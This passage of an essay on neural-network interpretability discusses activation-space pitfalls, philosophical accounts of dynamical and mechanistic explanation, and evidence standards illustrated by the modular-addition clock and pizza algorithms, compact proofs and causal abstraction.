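Activity also reflects the inputs, and some of its structure may have nothing to do with how the network computes. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that people who study one layer's activity in isolation are therefore likely to find features of the activations instead of features of the model.

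A network that adds two numbers can have structure in its activity that it does not use. Suppose one hidden unit copies x, another copies y, and the output is their sum. If y equals x² in every example, the hidden activity lies on a parabola. This parabola is as real as the character-counting curve, but the network does not use it. Its weights treat x and y separately, and it would still add them correctly if y were unrelated to x.

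The Apollo researchers also describe a model that represents red and blue squares and circles, and whose later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder would tend to learn four features, such as "red square", because then only one feature is active at a time, whereas separate colour and shape features would require two. In another example, a layer approximates x² using ten hidden units. The next layer reads only one direction in this ten-dimensional activity, and the activity alone is not enough to identify that direction.

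Several readers replied that interventions can show whether the model uses a feature, because changing an unused feature should have no effect. The Apollo researchers accept interventions as evidence that a feature has an effect, but doubt that interventions can distinguish the model's own feature from a similar direction. Interventions can also mislead because, according to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2024), changing activity along a direction can have the expected effect on the output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce it.

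Suppose unit 1 is 1 when a feature is present and 0 otherwise, but has no connection to the output. Unit 2 controls the output but stays at 0 for every input. A researcher takes the activity with the feature, (1, 0), and copies its component along the diagonal (1, 1) into a run without the feature. This changes the activity from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the output changes because unit 2 has moved. The diagonal appears to carry the feature to the output, although the feature has no effect on the output in normal use.

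The character-counting experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because Gurnee and colleagues added the difference between two averages of recorded activity. In the example with two units, adding that difference, (1, 0), leaves the output unchanged. They also showed that the weights of particular heads align the curve for the count with the curve for the width, which would be a strange coincidence if the model didn't use the curves.

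Another reply to the post was that "red square" is still a useful feature to find, since it shows that the model represents both red and square, and researchers can work out their separate effects afterwards. The Apollo researchers answered that the same is true of the raw activations, which describe the activity exactly. They think the whole task is to find the right parts by looking at how the model uses them. They recommend using information from several layers or splitting up the weights directly, as parameter decomposition does. They concede that their argument is not conclusive.

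One reader pointed out that weights have the opposite weakness. Someone could know exactly how a classifier separates A from B without knowing whether it is safe, because that depends on what A and B are. This is a good reason to keep studying activity. Even the researchers who explained the curve detectors by their weights first had to find out what the units respond to.

### What remains unexplained

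Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says only that attribution graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing* reports that the graphs give satisfying insight on about 25% of prompts and are harder to read when a feature's role is to prevent an output.

The Jacobian lens leaves out most of the activity. A small number of lens directions can rebuild at most 10% of the variance in any layer, and in roughly the first third of the layers the readings are mostly noise. The standard lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. The swaps showed that a small share of the variance can still matter a great deal. But the model can still write fluently and parse its input with this part suppressed, so activity that the lens doesn't describe can support both abilities.

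The account of character counting has gaps too. It does not explain how the model determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length, how it allows for uncertainty in its count, or how it handles words made of several tokens. For steps that involve meaning, such as choosing "aluminum", Gurnee and colleagues identified only features and gave no geometric description.

Their method is also hard to apply elsewhere. To find the curve, they averaged the activity for each count, which required knowing that the relevant variable was the number of characters since the last line break. They had first tried to work without features and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. Features helped them find the right variables, but only after they had used specially constructed texts to test what the features tracked. Automatic labels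 cannot yet replace those tests, because T-Tech found that they often miss the part that features play in counting.

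## When an account explains and when it only describes

A map of fixed points may explain how a network works or only summarize what it does. Psychologists had a similar argument around 1990, when many of them used small trained networks as models of the mind. Michael McCloskey argued in *Networks and Theories* (1991) that these networks are neither theories of cognition nor simulations of theories, although they can help people develop theories. If a network reproduces a pattern in human behaviour, someone still has to work out why the pattern occurs.

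In *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, Green (2001) imagines a historian who trains a network on the conditions that preceded many uprisings. Given the conditions just before the French Revolution, the network outputs the overthrow of the government, and it gets the other cases right too. But its hidden units don't correspond to anything in history or political science, so Green doubts that the historian has learned anything about why revolutions happen.

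McCloskey thought networks could still be useful in the way laboratory animals are, because researchers can do experiments on them that they can't do on people. Green objected that rats share much of their physiology and evolutionary history with people, while nobody had shown that networks resemble people in any relevant way. This objection matters only when researchers use a network as a model of the mind, because explaining the network itself doesn't require it to resemble anything else.

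In 1993, Mark Seidenberg replied to this kind of criticism by distinguishing descriptive theories from explanatory ones, as Goldsmith recounts in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing* (1998). Descriptive theories summarise the data on one phenomenon and may predict more of it, while explanatory theories rely on a few general principles with independent support. Seidenberg's example was a network he had built with James McClelland that turns printed words into sounds. Many psychologists believed that people read regular words by one process and irregular words by another. The network handled both, as well as invented words, with a single process. He regarded the single-process claim about reading as the theory, and the network as a way of developing it. McClelland (2009) similarly treated models as a way to explore ideas, not as full accounts of the mind.

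Goldsmith adds that the building blocks of such theories are more abstract properties of networks, such as attractors, rather than units or weights. David Plaut and Tim Shallice, for example, studied networks that imitate deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people confuse both words that look alike and words with related meanings. They varied the architecture, the training procedure and the way they tested the damaged networks, and the same mixture of errors kept appearing. In every version, the meanings of familiar words had become attractors.

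Calling a state an attractor does little to explain why a network returns to it, because an attractor is by definition a state to which nearby states return. A dynamical explanation therefore needs to do more than apply the term.

### A law for two fingers

Philosophers have mostly argued about this using an equation for finger movements. Hold up both index fingers and move them from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers. As you speed up, you will at some point slip into a mirror-image movement, with both fingers pointing inwards and then both outwards. In 1985 Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz described this with one equation,

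dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

where φ is the difference in phase between the fingers. It is 0° for mirror-image movement and 180° for parallel movement, and the ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up.

The analysis works as it did for the two-unit network. Near 0°, small displacements change at a rate of −(a + 4b), which is always negative, so the mirror-image movement is stable at any speed. Near 180°, the rate is a − 4b, which is negative only if b/a is above 0.25. The parallel movement therefore stops being an attractor above a certain speed. The equation also predicts that slowing down again will not bring the parallel movement back, because the fingers have already switched to the mirror-image movement, which remains stable.

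The equation contains nothing about nerves or muscles, and versions of it also fit how animals walk and how two people coordinate their movements. Tim van Gelder compared explanations of this kind to Newton's explanation of planetary motion. Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein likewise defend dynamical explanations that do without mechanisms. According to Zednik's *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation* (2011), most philosophers have treated all dynamical explanations as covering-law explanations, which explain an event by deducing it from a general law and the starting conditions.

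A well-known problem with covering-law explanations is that a law can predict something without explaining it. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it. *In Defense of Dynamical Explanation* (Nolen, 2013) replies that everyday correlations are a poor comparison for scientific models that predict data they were not fitted to, and uses research on epilepsy to argue that dynamical models can meet the same standards as mechanistic ones. The finger equation also does better than the barometer because it correctly predicts what happens when the fingers are pushed out of rhythm, whereas pushing the barometer's needle down won't bring rain.

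### What the mapping demand rules out

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, set a stricter standard, by which a model explains a phenomenon only if elements of the model map plausibly onto elements of the mechanism that produces it. A mechanism here is a set of parts and their activities, organised so that together they produce the phenomenon. On their view, a model without such a mapping only redescribes the phenomenon, however accurate it is. Craver's reason is that an explanation should show why a law holds, and therefore when it would stop holding.

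The two-unit memory shows what this demand can achieve. Suppose an observer can record the activity but knows nothing about the weights. Let k be half the difference between the units' activations. The observer might fit this law to the recordings:

dk/dt = 0.5k − 0.3k³

It has attractors at about 1.29 and −1.29, and it correctly predicts which of them the activity will reach. When the two activations are equal and opposite, the network's own equation gives

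dk/dt = −k + w tanh(k)

where w is the strength of the inhibition, 1.5 in this network. The two equations make similar predictions as long as nobody touches the network. But if the inhibition weakens to 0.75, the second equation correctly predicts that the memory will disappear. The fitted law makes no prediction about this, because neither 0.5 nor 0.3 stands for a connection.

Unlike a connection, an attractor is not a part of the network that someone can remove while leaving everything else unchanged. One way to eliminate the attractor at 1.29 is to apply a constant input that pushes A down and B up by equal amounts. As the input grows, the attractor and the saddle move towards each other until, at an input of about 0.21, they meet and vanish, leaving only the attractor on the other side. The map still predicts what a push will do. Without the constant input, activity pushed from 1.29 to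 0.1 will return, but activity pushed to −0.1 will not.

Kaplan and Craver's demand, as I would apply it here, does not rule out attractors, though a stricter demand that every term in an explanation name a removable part would. The elements of the second equation have counterparts in the network: w is a connection strength, and k is a property of the two units together. The attractors follow from the equation by algebra, which also shows that they exist because w is greater than 1, so the explanation is not circular.

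### Between laws and mechanisms

Zednik argues that some dynamical explanations state laws, as the finger equation does, while others describe mechanisms. What differential equations represent depends on how people interpret their terms. In the two-unit network, the parts are the units, their operation is to inhibit each other, and their organisation is the loop between them. The equations describe all three, so for Zednik a dynamical explanation of this network can also be mechanistic.

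The three-bit memory with a thousand units is less straightforward, because no unit or small group of units stores a particular bit. But Zednik counts Elman's analysis of a network that predicts the next word as mechanistic, because it identifies operations the network carries out, such as telling singular from plural, even though each is spread over the whole hidden layer. By that standard, holding a bit and switching it could be operations of the three-bit memory. This stretches the idea of a mechanism, though, since the explanation names operations without saying which parts perform them.

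The philosopher David Barack calls explanations of this kind "pseudomechanistic". He argues that they meet some but not all of the requirements for a mechanistic explanation, and that they describe dynamical systems, which he considers distinct from mechanisms. This fits the three-bit memory rather well. Its attractors and saddles form an organised whole that accounts for the behaviour, but they are not working parts. The distinction is harder to apply to an artificial network, where one equation defines both the dynamical system and the mechanism. It makes more sense as a claim about kinds of system. The network of two units that inhibit each other and the network of a thousand units that excite each other are different mechanisms, yet both follow the same equation for k.

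Gervais (2015), in *Mechanistic and non-mechanistic varieties of dynamical models in cognitive science*, argues that adding claims about the underlying parts can turn a dynamical model into a mechanistic one. The observer of the two-unit network could do this by varying the inhibition and refitting the law each time. They would find that the first coefficient is w − 1, the strength of the inhibition minus the leak.

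Gervais also defends models that nobody has upgraded. He agrees with the critics that accurate predictions, answers to what-if questions and wide application are not enough to make a model explanatory. But he argues that such models can also provide understanding by de Regt's criterion, which is met when someone can foresee a model's results without exact calculation.

His example is Henning Voss's model of anticipation. In one version, a system follows the same rule as a second system, but also receives a push whenever its own state a moment ago differs from the second's present state. If the pushes die away, those two states are equal, so the first system's present state must be the one the second will reach a moment from now. A reader can see why the first system runs ahead without knowing what either system consists of.

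Gervais concedes that one may deny that understanding is enough for explanation. The fitted law for the two-unit memory suggests that the word "explanation" matters less than the dispute implies, because we can state which questions the law answers whatever we call it. We can predict from the law that a push across zero will flip the bit, so it is more than a record of past activity. It doesn't help us predict the effect of changing the weights.

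### When the equations are the system

Kaplan and Craver were writing about neuroscience, where researchers must guess the equations for a system they can only partly observe. Their mapping demand helps separate equations that reflect the parts of a brain from equations that merely fit the recordings. In an artificial network, the equations define the system, so the full set meets the demand perfectly, even for an image classifier that nobody can explain.

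The same classifier is a problem for the covering-law theory. Green points out that running a network is a mathematical derivation, since the program and the input allow only one result. If deduction from equations and starting conditions were enough for an explanation, anyone who ran the classifier would have explained its answer. A supporter of covering laws could fairly reply that a list of weights isn't a general law, but then explanation depends on the generality of the law as well as on the deduction.

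Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, makes a broader objection to the mechanists. An enormous range of models represent a system as organised parts that change according to dynamic principles, but only a few seem to explain anything, so mechanists need further constraints to pick out the good ones. For example, the two-unit weight matrix can be split into single connections or into a difference and a sum. Both splits map exactly onto the network, so the mapping demand gives no reason to prefer either.

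Randall Beer's simulated agent, which Zednik discusses at length, shows how much remains to be explained even when the equations are known. A circle or a diamond falls towards the agent, which has to move sideways to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Fourteen equations govern the units of its recurrent network, and two more govern the positions of the agent and the object. Artificial evolution set the network's parameters. The evolved agent moved back and forth under the object before settling on a response, and nobody could have identified this scanning just by reading the sixteen equations.

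Beer explained the scanning by dividing the system into the agent, meaning its network and body, and the environment. For each position of the object relative to the agent, he worked out the sideways velocity towards which the network was driving the agent. The agent reverses direction if it stays long enough in a region where the network drives it the other way, and overshoots if it leaves the region too soon. Each movement changes what the agent senses, which changes the velocity towards which the network drives it.

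Beer then explained the network's half of this loop by the contributions of individual units. Four of the five units between the sensors and the motors together produce approximately the pattern of velocities he had found, and the fifth plays no significant role. Zednik regards this as a mechanism within a mechanism. It also illustrates how a dynamical explanation can reach the units without starting from them. All sixteen equations were available from the beginning, so Beer's contribution was to choose parts that made the scanning understandable.

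The mapping demand becomes useful again once someone simplifies the equations, because a simplified model can fit the network's activity and still be wrong about the network. In tests, Valente and colleagues' low-rank replacements reproduced activity well even where their weights differed greatly from the true ones. In the network that adds two numbers, position along the parabola describes the activity accurately but does not correspond to any single quantity that the weights act on.

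Some philosophers argue that a mapping is not always necessary. Frances Egan defends explanations that identify the mathematical function a system computes and show how computing it amounts to exercising some ability in the system's normal environment. The three-bit memory's function returns the last pulse received on each input. Identifying this function explains why the network is useful as a memory, but the explanation applies equally to every network that performs the task. An explanation of this kind could not distinguish Turner and colleagues' two timing networks on the intervals they were trained on, although the two work and fail in different ways.

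*Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (Ross, 2014) analyses a dynamical model that Ross thinks explains without fitting the mechanists' framework. She draws on Robert Batterman's account of minimal models, which deliberately leave out details to explain why systems that differ in those details behave alike. The equation for k explains why both the two-unit and the thousand-unit network can store a bit better than a complete list of either network's connections would, because most of the list is irrelevant to what they share. However, showing that a given network obeys the equation requires going back to its weights, so a minimal model relies on a mapping at least once for each network it covers.

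### Causes that trigger and causes that structure

Another proposal is that activity and weights are different kinds of cause, so the two camps are answering different questions. The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes, which set off an event, from structuring causes, which explain why the trigger has that effect and not another. Kevin Mitchell, Aliya Rumana and Peter Tse discuss this and related distinctions in The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*. Mitchell, a neuroscientist, describes neural activity as a cause that produces further events, and the arrangement of synapses as a cause on which that activity's effects depend.

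In the two-unit network, a pulse to B triggers the switch from one memory to the other. The weights determine how the network responds to the pulse. If both were −0.75, the same pulse would have only a passing effect. The pulse explains why the output changed when it did, and the weights explain why the change lasted. These explanations don't contradict each other.

The distinction also helps in interpreting experiments on language models. If adding a direction to a model's activity changes the output, activity along that direction can trigger the change. That result doesn't show why the activity has this effect, which depends on the weights in later layers.

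Rumana, a philosopher, accepts the distinction but doubts that both kinds should count as causes in the same sense. In her view, the structure of a nervous system explains how an animal can perform a task, while its activity explains how a particular performance actually happens. She adds that neuroscientists can rarely change a neuron's structure precisely enough to find out what the neuron responds to, so they usually vary the task instead. The difference between what a network could do and what it is doing also applies to artificial networks, but her practical point doesn't, because anyone can change a single weight and run the same input again.

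But activity can be part of the structure as well as the trigger, because a network's present activity helps to determine what a pulse does, just as its weights do. If the two-unit network already holds the bit that a pulse to B would store, the pulse has no lasting effect. Tse and Mitchell make the same point about neurons, whose criteria for firing can change from moment to moment with the context. In a transformer, the text so far determines where an attention head attends, and therefore which activity can influence the next word.

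Although an attractor isn't a weight, it belongs with the structuring causes because it summarises what the weights will do to any activity nearby. It can't be a trigger, because it isn't an event. So people who explain a network by its dynamics can cite structuring causes as well as triggers. Like people who explain it by its connections, they are trying to say why a pulse has the effect it has. The two groups disagree about whether to do so with a map of state space or a list of connections, and separating the two kinds of cause doesn't settle that disagreement.

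Mitchell and his student Henry Potter also count history, including development and past experience, among the causes of behaviour. For a trained network, the corresponding history is its training, which explains why it has these weights. An account of training can be correct without competing with a description of what the weights now do.

Rumana also recommends that researchers first locate the activity that triggers a behaviour and then study the structure that gives this activity its effect. Torre and colleagues did much the same with their noise-driven networks. They used trajectories to find out when the activity switched, then examined units and weights to find out why.

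## Tests for a satisfactory explanation

Anyone who claims to have explained a network should give evidence, and most of the evidence researchers offer comes from six tests. A good explanation should do well on all six, but researchers can pass each test without understanding the network.

- Predict the output for new inputs. Success shows that the explanation is more than a summary of old recordings. But a copy of the network also passes, and so does any correct method of solving the task, whether or not the network uses that method.
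- Predict the effect of an intervention. Success shows that the explanation has picked out something that makes a difference, which recordings alone can't show. But some predictions are too easy. Damage usually makes performance worse, and anyone can predict that without knowing what the damaged part does.
- Rebuild the function from the description, as researchers did when they wrote curve detectors by hand. Success shows that the description leaves out nothing essential. But anyone can write a program that adds two numbers, and the program doesn't show how a trained network adds them.
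- Account for a measured share of the network's performance. This puts a number on what is still unexplained. But a wrong formula can score well if its results resemble those of the right one.
- Be the only account that fits. Two accounts that fit the same evidence may disagree about cases nobody has tried, so it matters whether there is a rival. The easy way to pass is not to look for one.
- Be simple enough for a person to grasp. An explanation that nobody can follow is hardly more use than the list of weights. But a simple story is easy to grasp whether or not it is true.

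### A chip that engineers understand

These tests are hard to evaluate when nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out the wiring of its 3,510 transistors, accurately enough for a simulation to run video games.

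Electrical engineering students learn what a satisfactory explanation of such a chip looks like. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. One instruction might be to add the contents of two registers, which are small stores for numbers. An adder does this using logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

Jonas and Kording treated three games as three behaviours and recorded every transistor on the chip while each game started up. They first analysed the wiring with a method for finding cell types in brains, which sorted the transistors of one region into several types. Some of these types had distinct roles, such as storing a value. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the sorting gave little idea of how the chip works.

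Next they disabled the transistors one at a time. Each of 1,560 transistors was needed for all three games, and each of another 186 for only one. Those needed for only one game belong to simple circuits such as adders, which have nothing to do with any particular game, but a neuroscientist might conclude from these results that some are specialised for Donkey Kong. The experiment meets the demand for evidence about causes, because it correctly identifies which transistors each game needs in order to start, but it shows almost nothing about what the transistors do.

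Recordings of activity were no more helpful. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the latest pixel, but none of the five shown in the paper is directly involved in setting that brightness. Jonas and Kording also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components. A few closely followed the chip's clock or the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but finding them doesn't explain how the chip processes information.

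These results are a warning to people who explain networks by either connections or activity, since the wiring diagram and the recordings were both complete. But they don't fairly test the best methods of either approach. For example, nobody searched for fixed points, and the compression assumed linear relationships that transistors don't obey. Jonas and Kording say that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known to expect them. People who study small artificial networks have both advantages, because they choose the task and can work out its mathematics beforehand.

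### Addition on a clock face

The most thoroughly studied task of this kind is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small one-layer transformer, with four attention heads and 512 hidden units, to do this with 113 numbers instead of 12. It saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs during training, but eventually got nearly all the others right too.

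They found that the network turns addition into rotation. On a clock with 12 hours, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The algorithm begins by representing each number by the cosine and sine of its angle:

9 → (0, −1)

5 → (−0.87, 0.5)

Two identities from school trigonometry then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle, without the angle itself appearing anywhere:

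cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0 + 0.5 = 0.5

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.87 + 0 = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°, or 2 o'clock. Finally, every possible answer, with angle C, gets a score:

score = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C = cos(A + B − C)

The score is 1 for 2 o'clock, the right answer, and lower for every other hour, but 1 o'clock and 3 o'clock each get 0.87. The network widens the gap between the right answer and the others by doing the same calculation at several frequencies and adding the scores. On a second clock where each hour is 150 degrees, an answer one hour off would get −0.87. After adding the scores from both clocks, the right answer would get 2, its neighbours would get 0, and no wrong answer would get more than 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies.

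### Evidence from the weights and from the activity

Part of the evidence comes from the weights alone. Any list of 113 numbers is a sum of waves with different frequencies, and a Fourier transform measures how much of each frequency the list contains. The weights that turn each input number into activity contain significant amounts of only six of the 56 frequencies, and later parts of the network make significant use of five of these. The weights from the hidden units to the scores form a table with 113 rows and 512 columns. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce this table with an error of less than 0.55% of its overall magnitude.

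The ten patterns show what the last step uses from the hidden units, but not what those units compute. To find out what they compute, Nanda and colleagues recorded the hidden activity for every pair of inputs and measured it along the ten directions that the last step uses. Along each direction, the cosine or sine of the combined angle accounted for more than 90% of the variance. The formula for the final scores accounted for 95% of the variance in those scores.

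Interventions supported this. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the network's error, while removing any other frequency did not increase it. Removing the ten directions from the hidden activity made the network perform worse than random guessing. The researchers also found simple formulas, each with a single frequency, for the activity of 433 of the 512 hidden units. Replacing those units' activity with the formulas raised the error by only 3%.

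Keeping only the five frequencies in the scores reduced the error by 70%. The simplified account adds better than the network, as some finite automata classified strings better than the networks they came from. This supports the account of the main algorithm, but also means that it omits whatever causes the network's remaining errors.

The account also helped to explain grokking, the name researchers give to a sudden improvement late in training. The network quickly memorised its training examples but did badly on all other pairs for roughly 10,000 passes through the data before it suddenly improved. Nanda and colleagues went back to saved copies of the network and measured how well each one did with only the five frequencies. This measure improved gradually well before the jump, so the network was already building the algorithm when its results on new pairs had not yet improved.

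*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a later account of grokking, in which a memorising circuit competes with one that generalises. Researchers used this account to predict two new effects, which they then confirmed. In one, "ungrokking", a network that has learned to generalise loses the ability when training continues on too few examples. Predicting new effects is a stronger success than fitting the original curve. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump to generalisation would come, and their measure requires knowing which frequencies the finished network will use.

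### The clock and the pizza

A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a second algorithm in very similar networks. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and compared a standard transformer with one whose attention is fixed to give both inputs the same weight. Both place the numbers on circles. The standard transformer follows the algorithm described above, which they call the clock. The one with fixed attention takes the point halfway between the two inputs, a method they call the pizza.

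For 9 and 5, the halfway point is (−0.43, −0.25), at an angle of 210°, which is half of 270° + 150°. Doubling this angle gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. On the clock, 1 and 1 also add to 2, and their halfway point is at 30°, which doubles to 60°. All pairs with the same answer have their halfway points on one line through the centre, so the answers divide the circle into slices.

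The method has a weakness that the clock lacks. The numbers 4 and 10 also add up to 2, but they are on opposite sides of the circle, so the halfway point is at the centre and has no angle to double. In general the score depends on how far apart the inputs are:

clock score = cos(A + B − C)

pizza score = |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

The extra factor is 1 for the pair (1, 1), 0.5 for (9, 5) and 0 for (4, 10). A network can compensate by using several circles, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The fixed-attention network was right 33% of the time with only one circle left in place and 91% of the time with three.

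The two algorithms give the same answers when they work, so Zhong and colleagues used other tests to tell them apart. In the fixed-attention network, the score of the right answer depends strongly on the difference between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts, while in the standard network it hardly does. They also measured how the scores respond to small changes in the representation of each input. The pizza method uses only the average of the two representations, so a small change to either should have the same effect. The similarity between the two effects was 0.99 in the fixed-attention network and 0.33 in the standard one.

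When circles were isolated one at a time in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the network's scores. The clock formula, which is wrong for this network, accounted for about 75%. Without the pizza formula for comparison, someone could easily have concluded from the 75% that the clock formula was roughly right and the remaining variance was noise.

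Which of the two known algorithms a network learns depends on its width and on how freely its attention can vary. But most networks in Zhong and colleagues' experiments learned neither, even though the task is the best understood in the field. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. The others reached perfect accuracy with arrangements such as lines and twisted curves, which the paper leaves largely unexplained.

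*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are both versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Even so, they would still differ, because only the pizza has trouble with opposite numbers. Whether two networks work in the same way would then depend on how much detail the description includes.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

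Measuring the share of variance an explanation accounts for doesn't show how bad the rest could be. A stricter test is to use the explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* with 151 small transformers that pick out the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

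Running such a network on all 17 million possible inputs proves how accurate it is, but requires no understanding of how it works. Someone who does understand it should be able to check far fewer cases. These networks pay about 3.4 times as much attention to a number for each step up in its size, then copy the number that gets the most attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters, so a proof doesn't have to treat each order separately. The proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

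| What the proof uses | Number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (tries every input) | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The division of the network into attention, copying and a direct path | about 34 million | 95% |
| In addition, that attention depends mainly on the size of each number | about 2 million | 70% |

The guarantees are averages over the 151 networks. Proofs that use more of the explanation take less computation but give weaker guarantees, and Gross and colleagues found two reasons for this. First, the explanation is only approximately true. Among proofs that rely on a simplified attention pattern, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that fit the pattern more closely. Second, each simplified matrix is slightly off, and the proof has to allow for all these errors combining in the most damaging way, although in practice they don't.

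A low guarantee can therefore mean that the explanation is poor, or only that the proof's bound is loose. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical case instead of proving a bound for the worst case. ARC, which funded their work, asks for such an estimate in its challenge with tiny networks.

Modular addition is harder to treat in this way because it depends on a layer of ordinary hidden units. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that this layer doubles the angle by trying every input, not by explaining how it does so. Eight hidden units are enough to show the idea. Each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a pair of them can compute an absolute value. Write the halfway point as (x, y), which for 9 and 5 is (−0.43, −0.25). Four absolute values give

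|x| − |y| = 0.18

(|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2 = 0.35

The point (0.18, 0.35) lies at about 63°, close to the correct 60° and closest to 2 o'clock.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, showed that trained networks do a finer version of this. Each hidden unit responds most strongly when the halfway point lies at a certain angle φ, and pushes the answer towards the angle 2φ. For one frequency, the angles of the units are spread around the circle about three degrees apart. Adding up the contributions of all the units is like finding the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. If s is the angle of the halfway point and C that of a possible answer, the exact area is

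∫ max(0, cos(s − φ)) cos(C − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − C)

where φ runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is largest when C is twice s, which is the right answer.

The error of the rectangles depends on the gaps between the angles, which the weights determine. Yip and colleagues could therefore bound the layer's error for all inputs in time proportional to the number of weights. The bound is loose but still informative, because it is smaller than the typical size of the quantity the layer computes. It applies only to the hidden layer, so it doesn't guarantee the whole network's accuracy.

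Proofs can also help to choose between rival explanations. Two groups of researchers had studied networks that work out which single shuffle of, say, five cards has the same effect as two shuffles in a row, and had reached different conclusions about how the networks do it. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both groups had missed and turned their own explanation into a proof. The proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained, and checking it is three times as fast as trying every input. They could not get any useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations.

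That is good evidence that the new explanation is more complete, at least for the networks where the proof works. It is weaker evidence against the old explanations, because a cleverer proof might still succeed with them. People also have to write these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to using the proofs on larger models.

### When the map does the work

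For larger models, researchers often use a test called causal abstraction, which checks whether a network responds to interventions as an algorithm would. For example, an algorithm might add three numbers, x, y and z, by computing s = x + y and then s + z. To claim that a network uses this algorithm, a researcher has to propose a map from the network's activity to the value of s it represents.

The researcher then changes s in both the algorithm and the network. For example, the researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 4, but replaces the activity that supposedly represents s with the activity from a run on 5, 3 and 0. In the algorithm, s is now 5 + 3 = 8 and the output is 8 + 4 = 12, so the network should also output 12. If their outputs agree for all such changes, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This test is stricter than comparing outputs on ordinary runs, because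 a network that adds y and z first gives the same sums but should respond differently to the change.

But the result depends on which maps are allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, a sufficiently powerful map can match any neural network to any algorithm. For example, if the network's activity is different for every input, a researcher could build the map from a lookup table that identifies the input from the activity, adds x and y, and gives the result as the value of s. To set s to 8, the researcher would use the table to pick any activity that makes the network output 12. The network would pass the test even though the addition happens in the lookup table.

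Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which are too simple to perform much of the computation themselves. The restriction makes sense only if networks store their variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly nonlinear way. Its authors knew of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Some neuroscientists think even linear maps are too permissive, while others think they are too restrictive.

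Sutter and colleagues conclude that, without the restriction, there is no principled way to decide how much complexity in a map to accept for a better match. So the test works only together with an assumption about how networks store information. The result also depends on which variables the researcher chooses. In the clock algorithm, a linear map can recover the cosine and sine of the combined angle from the hidden activity, but it would do badly with the sum itself, which jumps from 112 back to 0.

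### Several circuits for one behaviour

Restricting the maps doesn't ensure that only one explanation passes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. The networks computed Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output.

They found that several circuits in the same network could reproduce its behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the same network under causal interventions, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network's activity.

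Having several explanations is not always a problem, since they can be compatible, as the two accounts of the two-unit memory are. It becomes a problem when two explanations pass the same tests but imply different results for an untested case. The results for Boolean functions suggest that researchers should expect this, at least in small networks, and that finding one circuit that works is no reason to stop looking for others.

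Sometimes several circuits fit because the network uses several. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found from different variants of one task can share few connections, and that a circuit from one variant can reproduce the model's behaviour poorly on another. The usual method produces one circuit per task, which assumes that the model handles every example in the same way. The paper's method instead groups examples that seem to involve similar computation and searches for a separate circuit for each group. The paper treats these groups as hypotheses to test, which seems right because the examples could have been grouped differently.

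### Simple for whom?

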